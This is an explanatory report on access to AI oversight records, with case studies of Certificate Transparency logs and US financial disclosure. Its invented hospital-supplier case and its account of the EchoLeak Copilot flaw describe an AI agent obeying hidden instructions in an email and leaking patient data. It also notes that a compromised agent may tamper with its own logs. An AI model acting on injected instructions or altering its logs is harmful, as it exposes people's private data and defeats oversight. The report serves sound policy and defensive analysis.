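# Who should be able to read AI oversight records, and what gets exposed

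## What AI oversight records contain and who might read them

Governments, companies and volunteers keep AI oversight records so that people outside the team running an AI system can check what the system did or how its developer made it. Some records are open to anyone, some go only to a public authority, and a few are held by an outside party who releases them under agreed conditions.

Letting more people read oversight records can do good or harm. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), US mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to include safety records in financial filings, and AI providers reduced the gaps in their systems' error rates after an independent audit published those gaps. But a published record can expose a patient's private information or give an attacker a method that works.

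### Three kinds of record

Incident reports describe events in which an AI system caused harm or, under some definitions, nearly did. Many come from volunteers and non-profit groups. The AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, for example, publish reports submitted by the public. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that gathers incidents from the news. Developers file other reports because laws in California, New York and the EU require them to report certain serious incidents to an authority. New York has adopted California's definition of these incidents, while the EU has its own. Companies also keep internal incident files, which include reports from users. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automatic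 monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Compute reports give how much computing power a developer used to train a model, usually as a number of arithmetic operations. Regulators use the figure to decide which models deserve closer attention; the EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call such thresholds imperfect proxies for risk, with the merit of being measurable. The developer produces and normally holds the figure. The EU's documentation form for general-purpose models has a heading for computing resources, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD.

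Agent logs are the most detailed of the three. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent's log as covering everything that goes in and comes out, including the user's prompts, the web pages the agent reads, its written reasoning and its actions. The deployer (the company that puts the agent to work) and the provider of a tool can each keep their own log. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that the deployer's log reveals more about the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log reveals more about the tool's effects.

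Logs are not kept for long by default. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 the AI developer Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage rules. From December 2027, the AI Act will require logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Even six months may run out before anyone notices an attack that an intruder planted gradually, a problem that *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) raises.

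These kinds of records overlap. An incident report may draw on an agent log, and whoever holds the log decides how much of it the report's readers see. Ezell and colleagues found that public incident databases, which depend on news and voluntary submissions, lack the logs and system details an investigator would need. Readers of these databases can often learn that an agent leaked data, but rarely why.

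### Public, regulator-only and escrowed disclosure

Under public disclosure, anyone may read the record, in full or with parts redacted. Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often favour public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify harm and governments have limited resources to look for it.

Under regulator-only disclosure, a company gives the record to a public authority that must keep it confidential, so the company can include information it would never publish. The weakness is that the authority may lack the staff to read the reports, or may not want them. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that regulators sometimes avoid soliciting reports that might reflect badly on them.

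Under escrowed disclosure, a third party called the custodian holds the record or a sealed proof of it, and releases it or reports on it only under conditions fixed beforehand, which might include a court order or a death. What gets disclosed depends largely on who wrote those conditions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a range of options for outside evaluators, from complete silence about a review to detailed or continuing public reports. Between these extremes, evaluators might publish a summary of their findings and the access they had, without the detailed evidence. The agreement could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings, though the public would still learn the purpose and dates of the engagement.

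A single record can combine these models through tiered access, where different readers may see different parts. In the EU's *Model Documentation Form*, crosses beside each item mark whether it is for the EU's AI Office, national authorities or companies that build the AI model into their own products. Those companies should receive their items without asking, while the authorities must request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose.

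Access can also change over time. A developer might send a regulator a short notice within days and the full analysis months later, or publish a security flaw only after warning everyone who can fix it.

### An invented report from a hospital supplier

Suppose a company that supplies artificial joints to hospitals lets an AI agent handle its delivery emails. On 3 March the agent opens a message from a courier firm the supplier has never used. The message contains an instruction to forward the week's delivery list, written in white text on a white background where a person would not see it. The agent forwards the list, which gives the courier firm the names, birth dates and operation dates of 212 patients. The supplier notices on 9 March and files a report.

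In 2025, researchers demonstrated something close to this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI office assistant. An email with hidden instructions could extract confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues observe that the public advisories omitted the details needed to pinpoint why Copilot followed the instructions.

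The fields below loosely follow the reporting template of Sidhu and colleagues, with separate fields for the log, the weakness and the remedy.

| Field | Who could use it, and for what | Harm from publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Date: 3 March, found 9 March | Other deployers search their own logs for that week; a regulator sees how long the leak went unnoticed | Together with other fields, it helps someone identify patients |
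| Model: name and version | Other users of that version can restrict it; investigators can group related incidents | Attackers learn which systems to try next |
| Deployer: the supplier's name | Hospitals and patients can demand answers | It narrows the search for patients; the supplier may lose contracts |
| Affected people: 212 patients at two hospitals | The hospitals warn them; a regulator judges how serious the leak was | Names or medical details expose the patients a second time |
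| Prompt and action log | Investigators reconstruct what the agent read and did | It contains patient data, the text of the attack, perhaps login tokens, and the supplier's own instructions to the agent |
| Weakness exploited: the agent treats text in an email as a command | The model's developer and other deployers can defend against it | Attackers can copy it |
| Cause: no human approved outgoing mail, and a filter missed the hidden text | A regulator can apportion fault; other companies check their own settings | Rivals learn how the supplier built its system; opposing lawyers get an admission |
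| Remedy: a person now approves mail to new addresses | Outsiders can test the repair, and other companies can adopt it | Attackers learn what they now have to get around, such as a message from a known address |

Three separate costs run through the right-hand column, and they call for different treatment.

The patients lose privacy, although they had no say in using the agent or filing the report. The loss lasts, since a birth date will be as sensitive in ten years as it is now. De-identification, the usual remedy, offers only limited protection. It removes details that show whom a record is about or who filed it, but if the report names the supplier, the hospital and the week, a neighbour may be able to work out whose hip it concerns. Sidhu and colleagues point to research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from anonymised data.

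The log and the weakness field give attackers most of the help they could get from the record. A flaw is much less useful to an attacker once it has been repaired, which is a reason to delay disclosure rather than keep the information secret permanently. Bommasani and colleagues accordingly recommend advance notice to those who can fix a specific vulnerability. Delay probably works less well for AI than for ordinary software. Wei and Heim explain that engineers can patch a security flaw, whereas unsafe behaviour in a model is probabilistic and harder to remove. Tricks that break one language model also often work on others. The supplier's new approval step protects only the supplier.

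Strategic leakage occurs when a competitor or a rival state learns something useful from a record. The risk is modest in the hospital case, where a competing supplier might study the agent's instructions. For a compute report, it is nearly the only harm, since a count of training operations identifies no patient and contains no attack. Bommasani and colleagues offer a sensible test, which is whether competitors already know the information. Publishing what they know does a company little harm, and what they don't know can go to the government if the government can keep it secure. Security matters because an archive of many companies' secrets would be worth breaking into.

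Leaks can also be deliberate. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attacker who targets a company solely because the law will then force it to file a report containing confidential information. They argue that publishing only totals does not fully solve this, because someone could submit carefully crafted reports, compare them with the published totals and infer details of a competitor's incident. They therefore separate the evidence a company should log from the information it should disclose. Ezell and colleagues similarly propose including redacted logs in the report and keeping fuller ones for investigators who ask.

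### Why a record with more readers may contain less

A filer can avoid all of these harms by leaving the damaging material out of the report. The supplier's engineer might admit to a regulator bound to secrecy that the company skipped human approval to save time. But if the hospitals' lawyers will read the same field, the engineer may write only "configuration error", and the regulator will learn less too.

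Some evidence suggests that filers behave this way. Wei and Heim cite research indicating that firms afraid of litigation may deliberately keep less documentation, and a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The survey is suggestive at most, because it recorded only what respondents said they would do, and they were doctors rather than AI companies. In arms control, Pustozerova and colleagues note that concern about exposing intellectual property contributed to under-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. They also give a counterexample from European aviation law, which combines a duty to report with mandatory de-identification and non-punitive treatment of the person reporting.

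How filers react thus depends on more than the number of readers. Wei and Heim studied nine US industries, among them nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and rail, and arrived at seven dimensions on which incident reporting systems differ:

- the policy goal, which is either learning from incidents or holding someone accountable for them;
- the actors who submit and receive reports, such as users, employees, companies and governments;
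- the type of incident: safety, rights or security;
- how far the risk has progressed, from a hazard (a system capable of causing harm) through a situation (that system in a setting where it could do so) and a near miss to actual harm;
- enforcement, meaning whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory;
- the anonymity of reporters, whose identity may be open to every reader, known only to some trusted parties, or known to nobody but themselves;
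- the action that follows a report: sharing it with trusted parties, disclosing it to the public or to affected people, an audit, or regulatory penalties.

A reporting system's goal constrains most of the other dimensions of its design. Wei and Heim found that systems serving both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because a voluntary channel for candid reports fails if the reporters expect fines. They suggest separate systems for separate goals. Designers of AI reporting have given these choices little thought. Of the 30 articles on the subject that Wei and Heim coded, 21 did not discuss reporters' anonymity and only three addressed all seven dimensions.

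Accountability can still be worthwhile. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because they deterred careless practices. Some of the laws exempted encrypted data, and companies covered by them did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

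### Sealing a record and judging a system

It is hard for an outsider to detect that something was left out of a log, but a hash makes later tampering easier to detect. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. If the supplier gives a custodian the hash of its log on 9 March, anyone who obtains the log later can recalculate the hash and compare it with the custodian's to see whether the log has changed since.

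This works without the custodian seeing a patient's name, although a short entry that outsiders could guess needs random data added before hashing (a salted hash). But a matching hash does not show that the log was complete or truthful on 9 March. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs, and a hash taken afterwards would match the manipulated version.

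Real oversight records range from public lists of website certificates to confidential reports by pilots. Five questions make it possible to compare them:

- Who had reason to look? The two hospitals would read the supplier's report closely. An official with a thousand others on the desk might not.
- What did the readers catch, and would someone have found it anyway?
- What leaked: personal details, methods of attack, or commercial and national secrets?
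- How did the right to read change what people filed? They may have reported less often or more vaguely, or they may have behaved better so as to have less to report.
- Who could check the keeper? A regulator, a database editor or a custodian can lose a record, alter it or leave it unread, and somebody else has to be in a position to notice.

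## Certificate Transparency: public logs of website certificates

Certificate Transparency is a system of lists that record the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Anyone may read the lists in full. Google proposed the system after an intruder broke into a Dutch company in 2011. The major browsers now reject most certificates that are missing from the lists.

### What a certificate does, and how DigiNotar's went wrong

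A certificate ties a domain name, such as google.com, to a public key. The key is a number that a browser uses to check that it has reached the real site and set up an encrypted connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates and are supposed to check first that the applicant controls the domain. An authority can, for example, ask the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's address records, according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*. Every browser has a list of authorities it trusts and accepts a certificate from any of them.

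This means an authority in one country can issue a certificate for a bank in another without the bank knowing, and browsers will accept it. Before Certificate Transparency, the bank had no complete list to search for such a certificate.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that browsers trusted worldwide. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report on the break-in by the security company Fox-IT, says the intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month thought it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate for google.com. By the time somebody posted it publicly on 28 August, an attacker had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and people in Iran.

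Browsers can check with an authority's server whether a certificate is still valid, and Fox-IT used these checks to estimate roughly how many victims there were. Checks on the false google.com certificate came from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out more, because DigiNotar's own logs were the only record of what it had issued and were no longer reliable. DigiNotar had generally kept them on the servers that the intruder controlled, and someone had tampered with them.

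### From the authority to the browser

A transparency log is a list that can only be added to and whose readers can check that nothing was altered or removed. A new certificate usually passes through the system as follows:

1. The authority checks the applicant and prepares a precertificate. This has the same contents as the final certificate, plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority needs this draft because the final certificate has to contain evidence of logging, so there must be something to log before the certificate exists.
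2. The authority sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log immediately returns a signed promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority copies the promises into the final certificate, signs it and delivers it to the site's owner.
4. When someone visits the site, the browser checks the promises. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* asks for promises from two logs if the certificate lasts up to 180 days and from three if it lasts longer. At least two different organisations must run those logs. If the promises are missing, Chrome blocks the page and shows a warning.
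5. Monitors, which are people or programs that read a log to find wrong entries, download each new entry. A bank can subscribe to a monitor and receive an alert whenever a certificate for its domain appears.

None of this prevents an authority from issuing a false certificate. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the specification for the system's second version by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, states that the logs rely on interested parties to detect false certificates. It also allows for a delay, so a false certificate can work for up to twice the promised period, usually two days, before readers can find it in the log.

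However, the authority has little room to be vague. Unlike the hospital supplier's engineer, who could fall back on "configuration error", it logs a record that is almost a copy of the certificate itself. The log's signed promise covers the certificate's contents, so it fails the browser's check if the authority logs one certificate and issues a different one.

### Checking the log with a few hashes

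A log operator could cheat by not adding an entry it promised to add, or by deleting an entry later. Readers can detect both without downloading the whole log, because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, where each hash above the bottom row is computed from the two hashes below it.

Take a log with eight entries, d0 to d7. The log hashes each entry to get h0 to h7, then hashes those in pairs, and continues until a single hash, called the root, remains:

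```
                     root
                 /          \
            h0123            h4567
           /     \          /     \
        h01      h23      h45      h67
       /   \    /   \    /   \    /   \
      h0   h1  h2   h3  h4   h5  h6   h7
```

The hash h23, for example, is the hash of h2 and h3 joined together. In Laurie and colleagues' design, the log puts one marker in front of an entry before hashing it and a different marker in front of a pair of hashes. Otherwise someone might pass off a pair of hashes as an entry. The log signs the root and the number of entries, which commits it to the whole list.

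Suppose a site owner wants proof that d3 is in the log. The owner has d3 and can calculate h3. The log then supplies three hashes:

- h2, which the owner combines with h3 to get h23;
- h01, which the owner combines with h23 to get h0123;
- h4567, which the owner combines with h0123 to get the root.

If the result matches the signed root, d3 is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof. A log operator who had left d3 out would have to find fake hashes that produce the same root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that when the hash function is sound.

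Three hashes are enough because 8 = 2<sup>3</sup>, so the tree has three levels above the entries' own hashes. Each doubling of the list adds one level and therefore one hash to the proof. Since 2<sup>30</sup> is just over a billion, a log with a billion entries needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, a common size, the proof is less than a kilobyte.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose a monitor saved the signed root when the log had six entries. At that point the root was the hash of h0123 and h45. Now the log has eight entries and sends the monitor h0123, h45 and h67. The monitor does two calculations:

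- It combines h0123 with h45 and compares the result with the old root.
- It combines h45 with h67 to get h4567, combines h0123 with that, and compares the result with the new root.

An operator that had changed or removed any of the first six entries could not find hashes that passed both tests. For a log of a billion entries, a consistency proof needs at most 31 hashes.

A dishonest log operator might instead keep two lists. It could show some browsers a list that includes a false certificate for google.com, and show Google's monitor a list without it. If each list only ever added entries, neither the browsers nor the monitor would notice anything alone. But they could expose the deception by comparing the roots they received, and the operator's signatures on those roots would prove it. If the lists are the same length, their roots will differ. If the lengths differ, the operator cannot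 produce a consistency proof from the shorter list to the longer one.

It is hard to get readers to compare what a log shows them. Laurie and colleagues call this comparison "gossip" and leave its design to others. They conclude that until it is in place, each log must count as a trusted third party. Chrome reduces the risk by requiring promises from two operators, since a dishonest authority would need both to help hide a certificate. Google also tests logs before Chrome accepts them, and according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, one test is whether a log looks the same from every point of view.

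A browser that checked a certificate by asking a log for an inclusion proof would reveal to the log which site its user was visiting. Chrome's policy avoids this by having the browser count the signed promises that arrive with the certificate.

### What readers caught at Symantec

On 14 September 2015, Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, issued a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com through its Thawte brand. Google had not requested it. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found the precertificate by checking the logs for its own name. It was valid for only one day and came from an internal test at Symantec. Somogyi and Eijdenberg had no reason to believe that it had put users at risk.

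The discovery depended partly on timing. Chrome had required logging since 1 January 2015, but only for "extended validation" certificates, for which an authority checks the applicant's identity more thoroughly. The google.com precertificate was one of these.

Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge, affecting five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. After a second audit, Symantec admitted issuing another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

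Outside readers found only a few of these certificates themselves. Symantec found most of them in its own audit, after outsiders showed that its first count was wrong. Sleevi thought logging ordinary certificates as well might have exposed the problem sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016.

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, whose company SSLMate offers a monitoring service, found another batch of certificates that Symantec had wrongly issued. SC Media's *Symantec caught issuing illegit certificates for second time in two years* puts the number at 108, including nine reportedly issued without the domain owners' permission. SecurityWeek's *Symantec Revokes Wrongly Issued Certificates* reports that Ayer spotted the certificates in the logs and confirmed with the owner of example.com that those for that domain were unauthorised.

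The investigation that followed found that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about their security weaknesses. The logs could not have shown either fact. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) cited a pattern of problems over several years and set out a schedule for withdrawing trust. Chrome 66, released in April 2018, stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, when compulsory logging had begun. Chrome 70 extended the ban that October to the rest of Symantec's old system. Symantec meanwhile sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

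People with no domain at stake also found errors in the logged certificates. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues, 2018) identified 16 certificates, issued by four authorities, with invalid embedded promises. One, from the Hungarian authority NetLock, contained entirely different names from its logged draft. NetLock replaced that certificate, and GlobalSign, another of the four, fixed its software.

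The same researchers also used the logs for a purpose well beyond checking on certificate authorities. They searched for names that imitated well-known services and found more than 126,000 potential phishing domains, including about 63,000 imitating Apple and 58,000 imitating PayPal. They relied on patterns in the names and visual inspection, so some of these domains may have been harmless.

### The Fina certificates that nobody noticed

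Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up the addresses of websites. Between 18 February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission and put them in the public logs. The earliest public report that Cloudflare lists is a post on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

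Even then, the news took two days to reach the right people. Cloudflare admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its staff misjudged two private reports, on 2 and 3 September. The company began to investigate only after Zhang (2025) identified three certificates that were still valid in a public mailing-list message, *Incident Report*. Fina had revoked all twelve by the next morning.

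Fina attributed the certificates to internal testing in which someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused them. An attacker would have needed the matching private key, a way to intercept traffic and victims whose devices trusted Fina. Fina told Cloudflare that the keys had never left its control and that it had destroyed them, but Cloudflare could not verify this.

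Cloudflare was better placed to notice than almost anyone. It runs transparency logs, and it also runs a monitor that warns its customers about certificates for their domains. Cloudflare blamed three failures of its own:

- Its monitor did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It had not built good enough filters for its own alerts, and it had too many names and certificates for staff to review by hand.
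- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

Others probably had less reason to look, because Apple, Android, Chrome and Mozilla did not accept Fina's certificates by default, though Microsoft and an EU trust list did. Mozilla's Ben Wilson replied to Zhang that Firefox had never trusted Fina.

Once people looked, they found more faulty certificates within about a day. Replies to Zhang's message pointed to one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and to others containing private network addresses or malformed names. One participant said it would take a while to list all of Fina's errors.

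transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* compares an unread log to security-camera footage that nobody watches, which helps to reconstruct a theft but does not stop it. For certificates, it adds, only the domain's owner can establish that an entry is false. A stranger might suspect the 1.1.1.1 certificates, but only Cloudflare could confirm that it had not asked for them.

The logged Fina certificates went unnoticed for about eleven times as long as DigiNotar's unlogged ones. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the logs, because an attacker was using DigiNotar's google.com certificate on hundreds of thousands of people, any of whom might have noticed. Without the logs, Fina's certificates might never have been discovered, but making the records public did not by itself ensure that anyone read them.

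### What the host names gave away

Certificates contain host names, the full names of machines or services, such as mail.example.com. Many reveal little of interest, but from others an attacker can learn what software an organisation runs or where its unfinished systems are. Scheitle and colleagues give "citrix", "staging" and "dev" as examples. They also counted 8.2 million names beginning with "cpanel", which indicates a website's control panel, where an attacker could try to guess passwords.

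To find out who was reading the logs for such names, they set up a honeypot, a decoy that records whoever approaches it. In April 2018 they created eleven host names, each beginning with twelve random characters so that nobody could plausibly guess it. They obtained a certificate for each name and did not reveal the names in any other way. They ran the server that answered address look-ups for the names, so they could see every request, and they recorded all traffic until mid-May.

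The first look-up for each name arrived between 73 seconds and about three minutes after the certificate entered a log. For nine of the eleven names, the first web connection followed within roughly one to two hours. For the other two, it took days. One machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, scanned 30 ports (the numbered entry points through which a computer accepts connections) on two of the decoys.

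The experiment shows that programs read the logs almost at once and that at least one reader behaved like an attacker. It does not show how often this leads to a break-in. Some of the early look-ups came from a company that sells information about security threats, and defenders have the same reasons as attackers to act quickly. But none of the machines that connected to the decoys identified themselves as responsible researchers normally do, so Scheitle and colleagues doubted that they belonged to academic or industrial researchers.

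The logs also make unlisted names easier to guess. The researchers combined common words from logged host names with other domains to make 210.7 million candidate names, then tested them. About 18.8 million existed, of which 17.7 million were missing from a large database of known names. An organisation can therefore lose some privacy because other organisations' certificates reveal common naming habits.

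Logging can also harm companies commercially by revealing their plans early. Ayer points out in *Why Chrome 53 is Rejecting Chase Bank's Symantec Certificate* that a certificate for a new website may have to go into a log before the company announces the product or acquisition the site is for. This is a mild form of strategic leakage, and it ends once the company makes its announcement.

### Why redaction failed

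The obvious remedy was to hide part of the name. Sleevi (2016), in *Policy Discussion*, opened a debate on Chrome's options. Unlimited redaction was unworkable because the owner of example.com would learn nothing from an entry reading "?.com". A milder version would hide only the part below a subdomain, so a log could contain "?.secret.example.com" but not "?.example.com".

With the first word hidden, as in "?.example.com", the owner would still have seen that somebody had a certificate under the domain. But large organisations often have different teams running their website and their mail, so the web team could not have told whether a new certificate was for a colleague's mail server or a false copy of the main site.

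Supporters of redaction had a reasonable case, because the internet's naming system lets domain owners decide what happens under their domains. Sleevi acknowledged that compulsory publication conflicted with that. Ben Laurie, who co-wrote the specification, suggested letting the owners decide how much to redact and ask for the revocation of any certificate that hid too much. Nick Lamb, a software developer who took part in the discussion, expected certificate authorities to misapply any such option and then use the complexity of the rules as an excuse.

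In May 2016, Sleevi announced in *Name Redaction* (2016) that Chrome would not accept redacted entries until these concerns were resolved. Symantec offered its customers redaction anyway, using a separate log that Chrome did not recognise. Chase Bank chose redaction for a public rewards site, and Chrome 53 blocked the site. Ayer found that United Airlines had also chosen redaction but replaced its certificates in time. Ayer partly blamed Symantec for telling customers only that browsers "may" show warnings.

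A formal proposal by Stradling and Messeri (2017), in *Certificate Transparency*, expired without adoption. Chrome still has no means of hiding names in publicly trusted certificates. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency*, guidance from the open-source project behind Chrome, argues that hidden names would also hide certificates from attackers and untrustworthy authorities. It describes what site owners can do instead:

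- They can get a wildcard certificate for "*.internal.example.com", which covers every name one level below without listing any. The drawback is that several machines may then depend on the same private key, so its theft does more damage.
- They can use a private certificate authority that only their organisation's devices trust. Its certificates stay out of the public logs.
- They can ask a public authority not to log a certificate and configure their own devices to accept it. Chrome will reject it everywhere else.

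These options keep secrets out of the log by changing the certificate or who trusts it. An unlogged certificate works only on devices the organisation controls, so it is of little use for impersonating a bank to the public.

### What made public logging workable

Certificates suit a public log because they are short and follow a standard format. A program can compare millions of them with a list of domains, and a domain's owner can usually tell whether a match is legitimate by checking which certificates it ordered. Even so, this can be hard, as Cloudflare's trouble with noisy alerts shows. Checking an AI agent's log would be much harder because it is longer and more varied.

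Most of the information was also public already. A website sends its certificate to every visitor, and Chromium notes that search services such as Censys were already collecting certificates from the web. The log therefore added little exposure for an ordinary public site. It mainly harmed internal servers and unannounced sites, whose certificates strangers would otherwise have had trouble finding. The invented hospital supplier's report would be worse off, because almost nothing in its log would have been public before the leak.

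The people best able to recognise a false certificate are usually the ones it would hurt. Google had reason to search the logs for google.com and the staff to do it. A small charity has the same interest but may never have heard of certificate logs, which is why monitoring services matter. Ayer's business gave him a reason to look at certificates for domains he did not own.

Browsers forced certificate authorities to log their certificates. Scheitle and colleagues found that many authorities made little use of the logs while Chrome's requirement was still far off, and that logging rose sharply from March 2018 as the deadline approached. Let's Encrypt alone began adding more than two million precertificates a day. According to *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements*, Chrome enforced the rule from July 2018 for every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April that year. If an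 authority had not logged its certificates, its customers' websites would have broken by the next morning, sooner than most regulators could have imposed a penalty.

This arrangement gives browser makers, especially Google, a great deal of power. Google has run logs, decided which logs and authorities Chrome would trust, and caught Symantec issuing certificates in Google's name. But outsiders could check the evidence against Symantec because the log entries were public, and the debate over redaction took place on an open mailing list. One participant, Richard Salz, still told Sleevi that the outcome had seemed settled from the start.

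The logging requirement also applies only where browsers enforce it. Most programs that look up website addresses do not check for logging, so Fina's certificates could have worked on devices that trusted Fina without appearing in a log. For that reason, Cloudflare called the discovery of the certificates lucky. It has urged the organisations that keep lists of trusted authorities to consider making logging a condition of inclusion, and it is working to add the same check to look-up software.

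## Company filings and bond trades: financial records open to investors

Companies that sell shares to the American public have to publish regular accounts of their business. Dealers in corporate bonds have to report their trades, and anyone can look up most of these within minutes. Investors read these records because, like site owners who read certificate logs, they stand to lose if something is wrong. But financial records contain far more information that competitors would want, so regulators have long experience with delaying their release and making them less precise.

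### Why companies have to publish

A company selling its shares knows much more about its prospects than buyers do. After the stock-market crash of 1929, Congress passed two laws to narrow that gap. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to file a registration statement before it offers shares to the public, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires it to keep reporting afterwards. The filings go to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which puts them online. Whether a company has to include a fact often depends on whether the fact is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

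The SEC does not vouch for the accuracy of company filings. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI developer filed to sell shares, states that no regulator has judged whether the document is accurate and that telling investors otherwise is a crime. Readers rely instead on outside auditors, who check the yearly financial statements, and on the threat of lawsuits. Investors who buy shares under a registration statement can sue if it was materially false or misleading, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care.

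Audits don't cover everything a company reports to investors. Anthropic's figures for the third quarter of 2026 were unaudited (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), and no accountant audits a company's description of the risks it faces. The only check on that description is legal liability, which encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because investors sue over omitted risks and hardly ever over unnecessary ones. Anthropic's original filing gave 90 pages to risk (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*).

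### TRACE: publishing what the regulator already knew

A corporate bond is a loan to a company that investors can buy and sell, mostly through dealers rather than on an exchange. Before 2002, an investor who asked a dealer for a price had little way to find out what others had just paid for the same bond, though the dealer usually knew.

The Trade Reporting and Compliance Engine (TRACE) began on 1 July 2002. The brokers' self-regulatory body, now called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), required dealers to report every trade in eligible bonds within 75 minutes. At first it published only some of the reports. Dealers had warned that publicity would harm trading in risky or rarely traded bonds, so FINRA started with the largest and safest issues. Asquith, Covert and Pathak (2013), in *The Effects of Mandatory Transparency in Financial Market Design*, set out the stages:

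| Phase | Start | Bonds whose trades became public | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2002 | Investment-grade bonds (those with a low risk of default) from issues of at least $1 billion, plus 50 riskier "high-yield" bonds | 520 by the end of 2002 |
| 2 | March 2003 | Issues of at least $100 million rated A- or better; from April, also 120 bonds with the lower rating BBB | About 4,650 in total |
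| 3A | October 2004 | Most of the remaining bonds | 9,558 more |
| 3B | February 2005 | Rarely traded bonds, many of them high-yield | 3,016 more |

TRACE provides unusually good evidence about who should read a record because trades were made public in phases. FINRA had been receiving reports on nearly all these bonds since 2002, so each later phase opened those reports to the public and changed little else. Researchers could therefore compare bonds whose trades had just become public with bonds whose trades only FINRA could see.

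*Market Transparency, Liquidity Externalities, and Institutional Trading Costs in Corporate Bonds* (Bessembinder, Maxwell and Venkataraman, 2006) used insurance companies' trades to study Phase 1 because there were no earlier TRACE reports to compare with. The researchers estimated that trading costs fell by about 50% for Phase 1 bonds and by about 20% for other bonds. An investor who knows what one bond sold for can bargain better over a similar one, which could explain the second drop. The saving on Phase 1 bonds was 4.9 to 7.9 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or roughly $490 to $790 on a $1 million trade. The largest dealers also lost market share. A before-and-after comparison can pick up other changes in the market, though the researchers adjusted for some, such as interest rate volatility.

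Phase 2 allowed a cleaner test. Edwards, Harris and Piwowar (2007) compared newly public bonds with three groups of bonds whose status had not changed, and found that costs fell relative to all three. Goldstein, Hotchkiss and Sirri (2007) studied the 120 BBB bonds FINRA had picked for the purpose. Costs fell for most trades, but not for very large ones or for bonds that rarely traded. Neither team found that publication increased trading.

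Asquith and colleagues later had data on all four phases, including the trades FINRA had never published and code numbers standing in for the dealers' names. This let them follow a bond as a dealer bought it and sold it on, and measure the dealer's margin directly. They found that:

- Trading costs fell by 18.5% per trade across the phases they could measure, and by 22.9% in Phase 3B.
- The dealer's margin on a bond passing from one customer to another, $2,562 on average, fell by $454. Dealers trading among themselves still paid much less than customers did.
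- Investors saved about $600 million a year in total.
- The number of trades fell by 11.7% overall and by 71.1% in Phase 3B, although the total value traded did not change significantly in any phase.

The drop in Phase 3B came from trades of under $100,000, the size typical of small investors. Supporters of TRACE had expected these trades to increase. Arthur Levitt of the SEC had predicted "more trading, more market liquidity, and perhaps even new business for bond dealers". The dealers' warning about rarely traded bonds was partly right. Trading may have fallen because thinner margins made it unprofitable for dealers to keep such bonds in stock. Dealers also had a financial interest in giving the warning, since Phase 3B bonds made up 5.1% of trades but 34.4% of the revenue that dealers lost.

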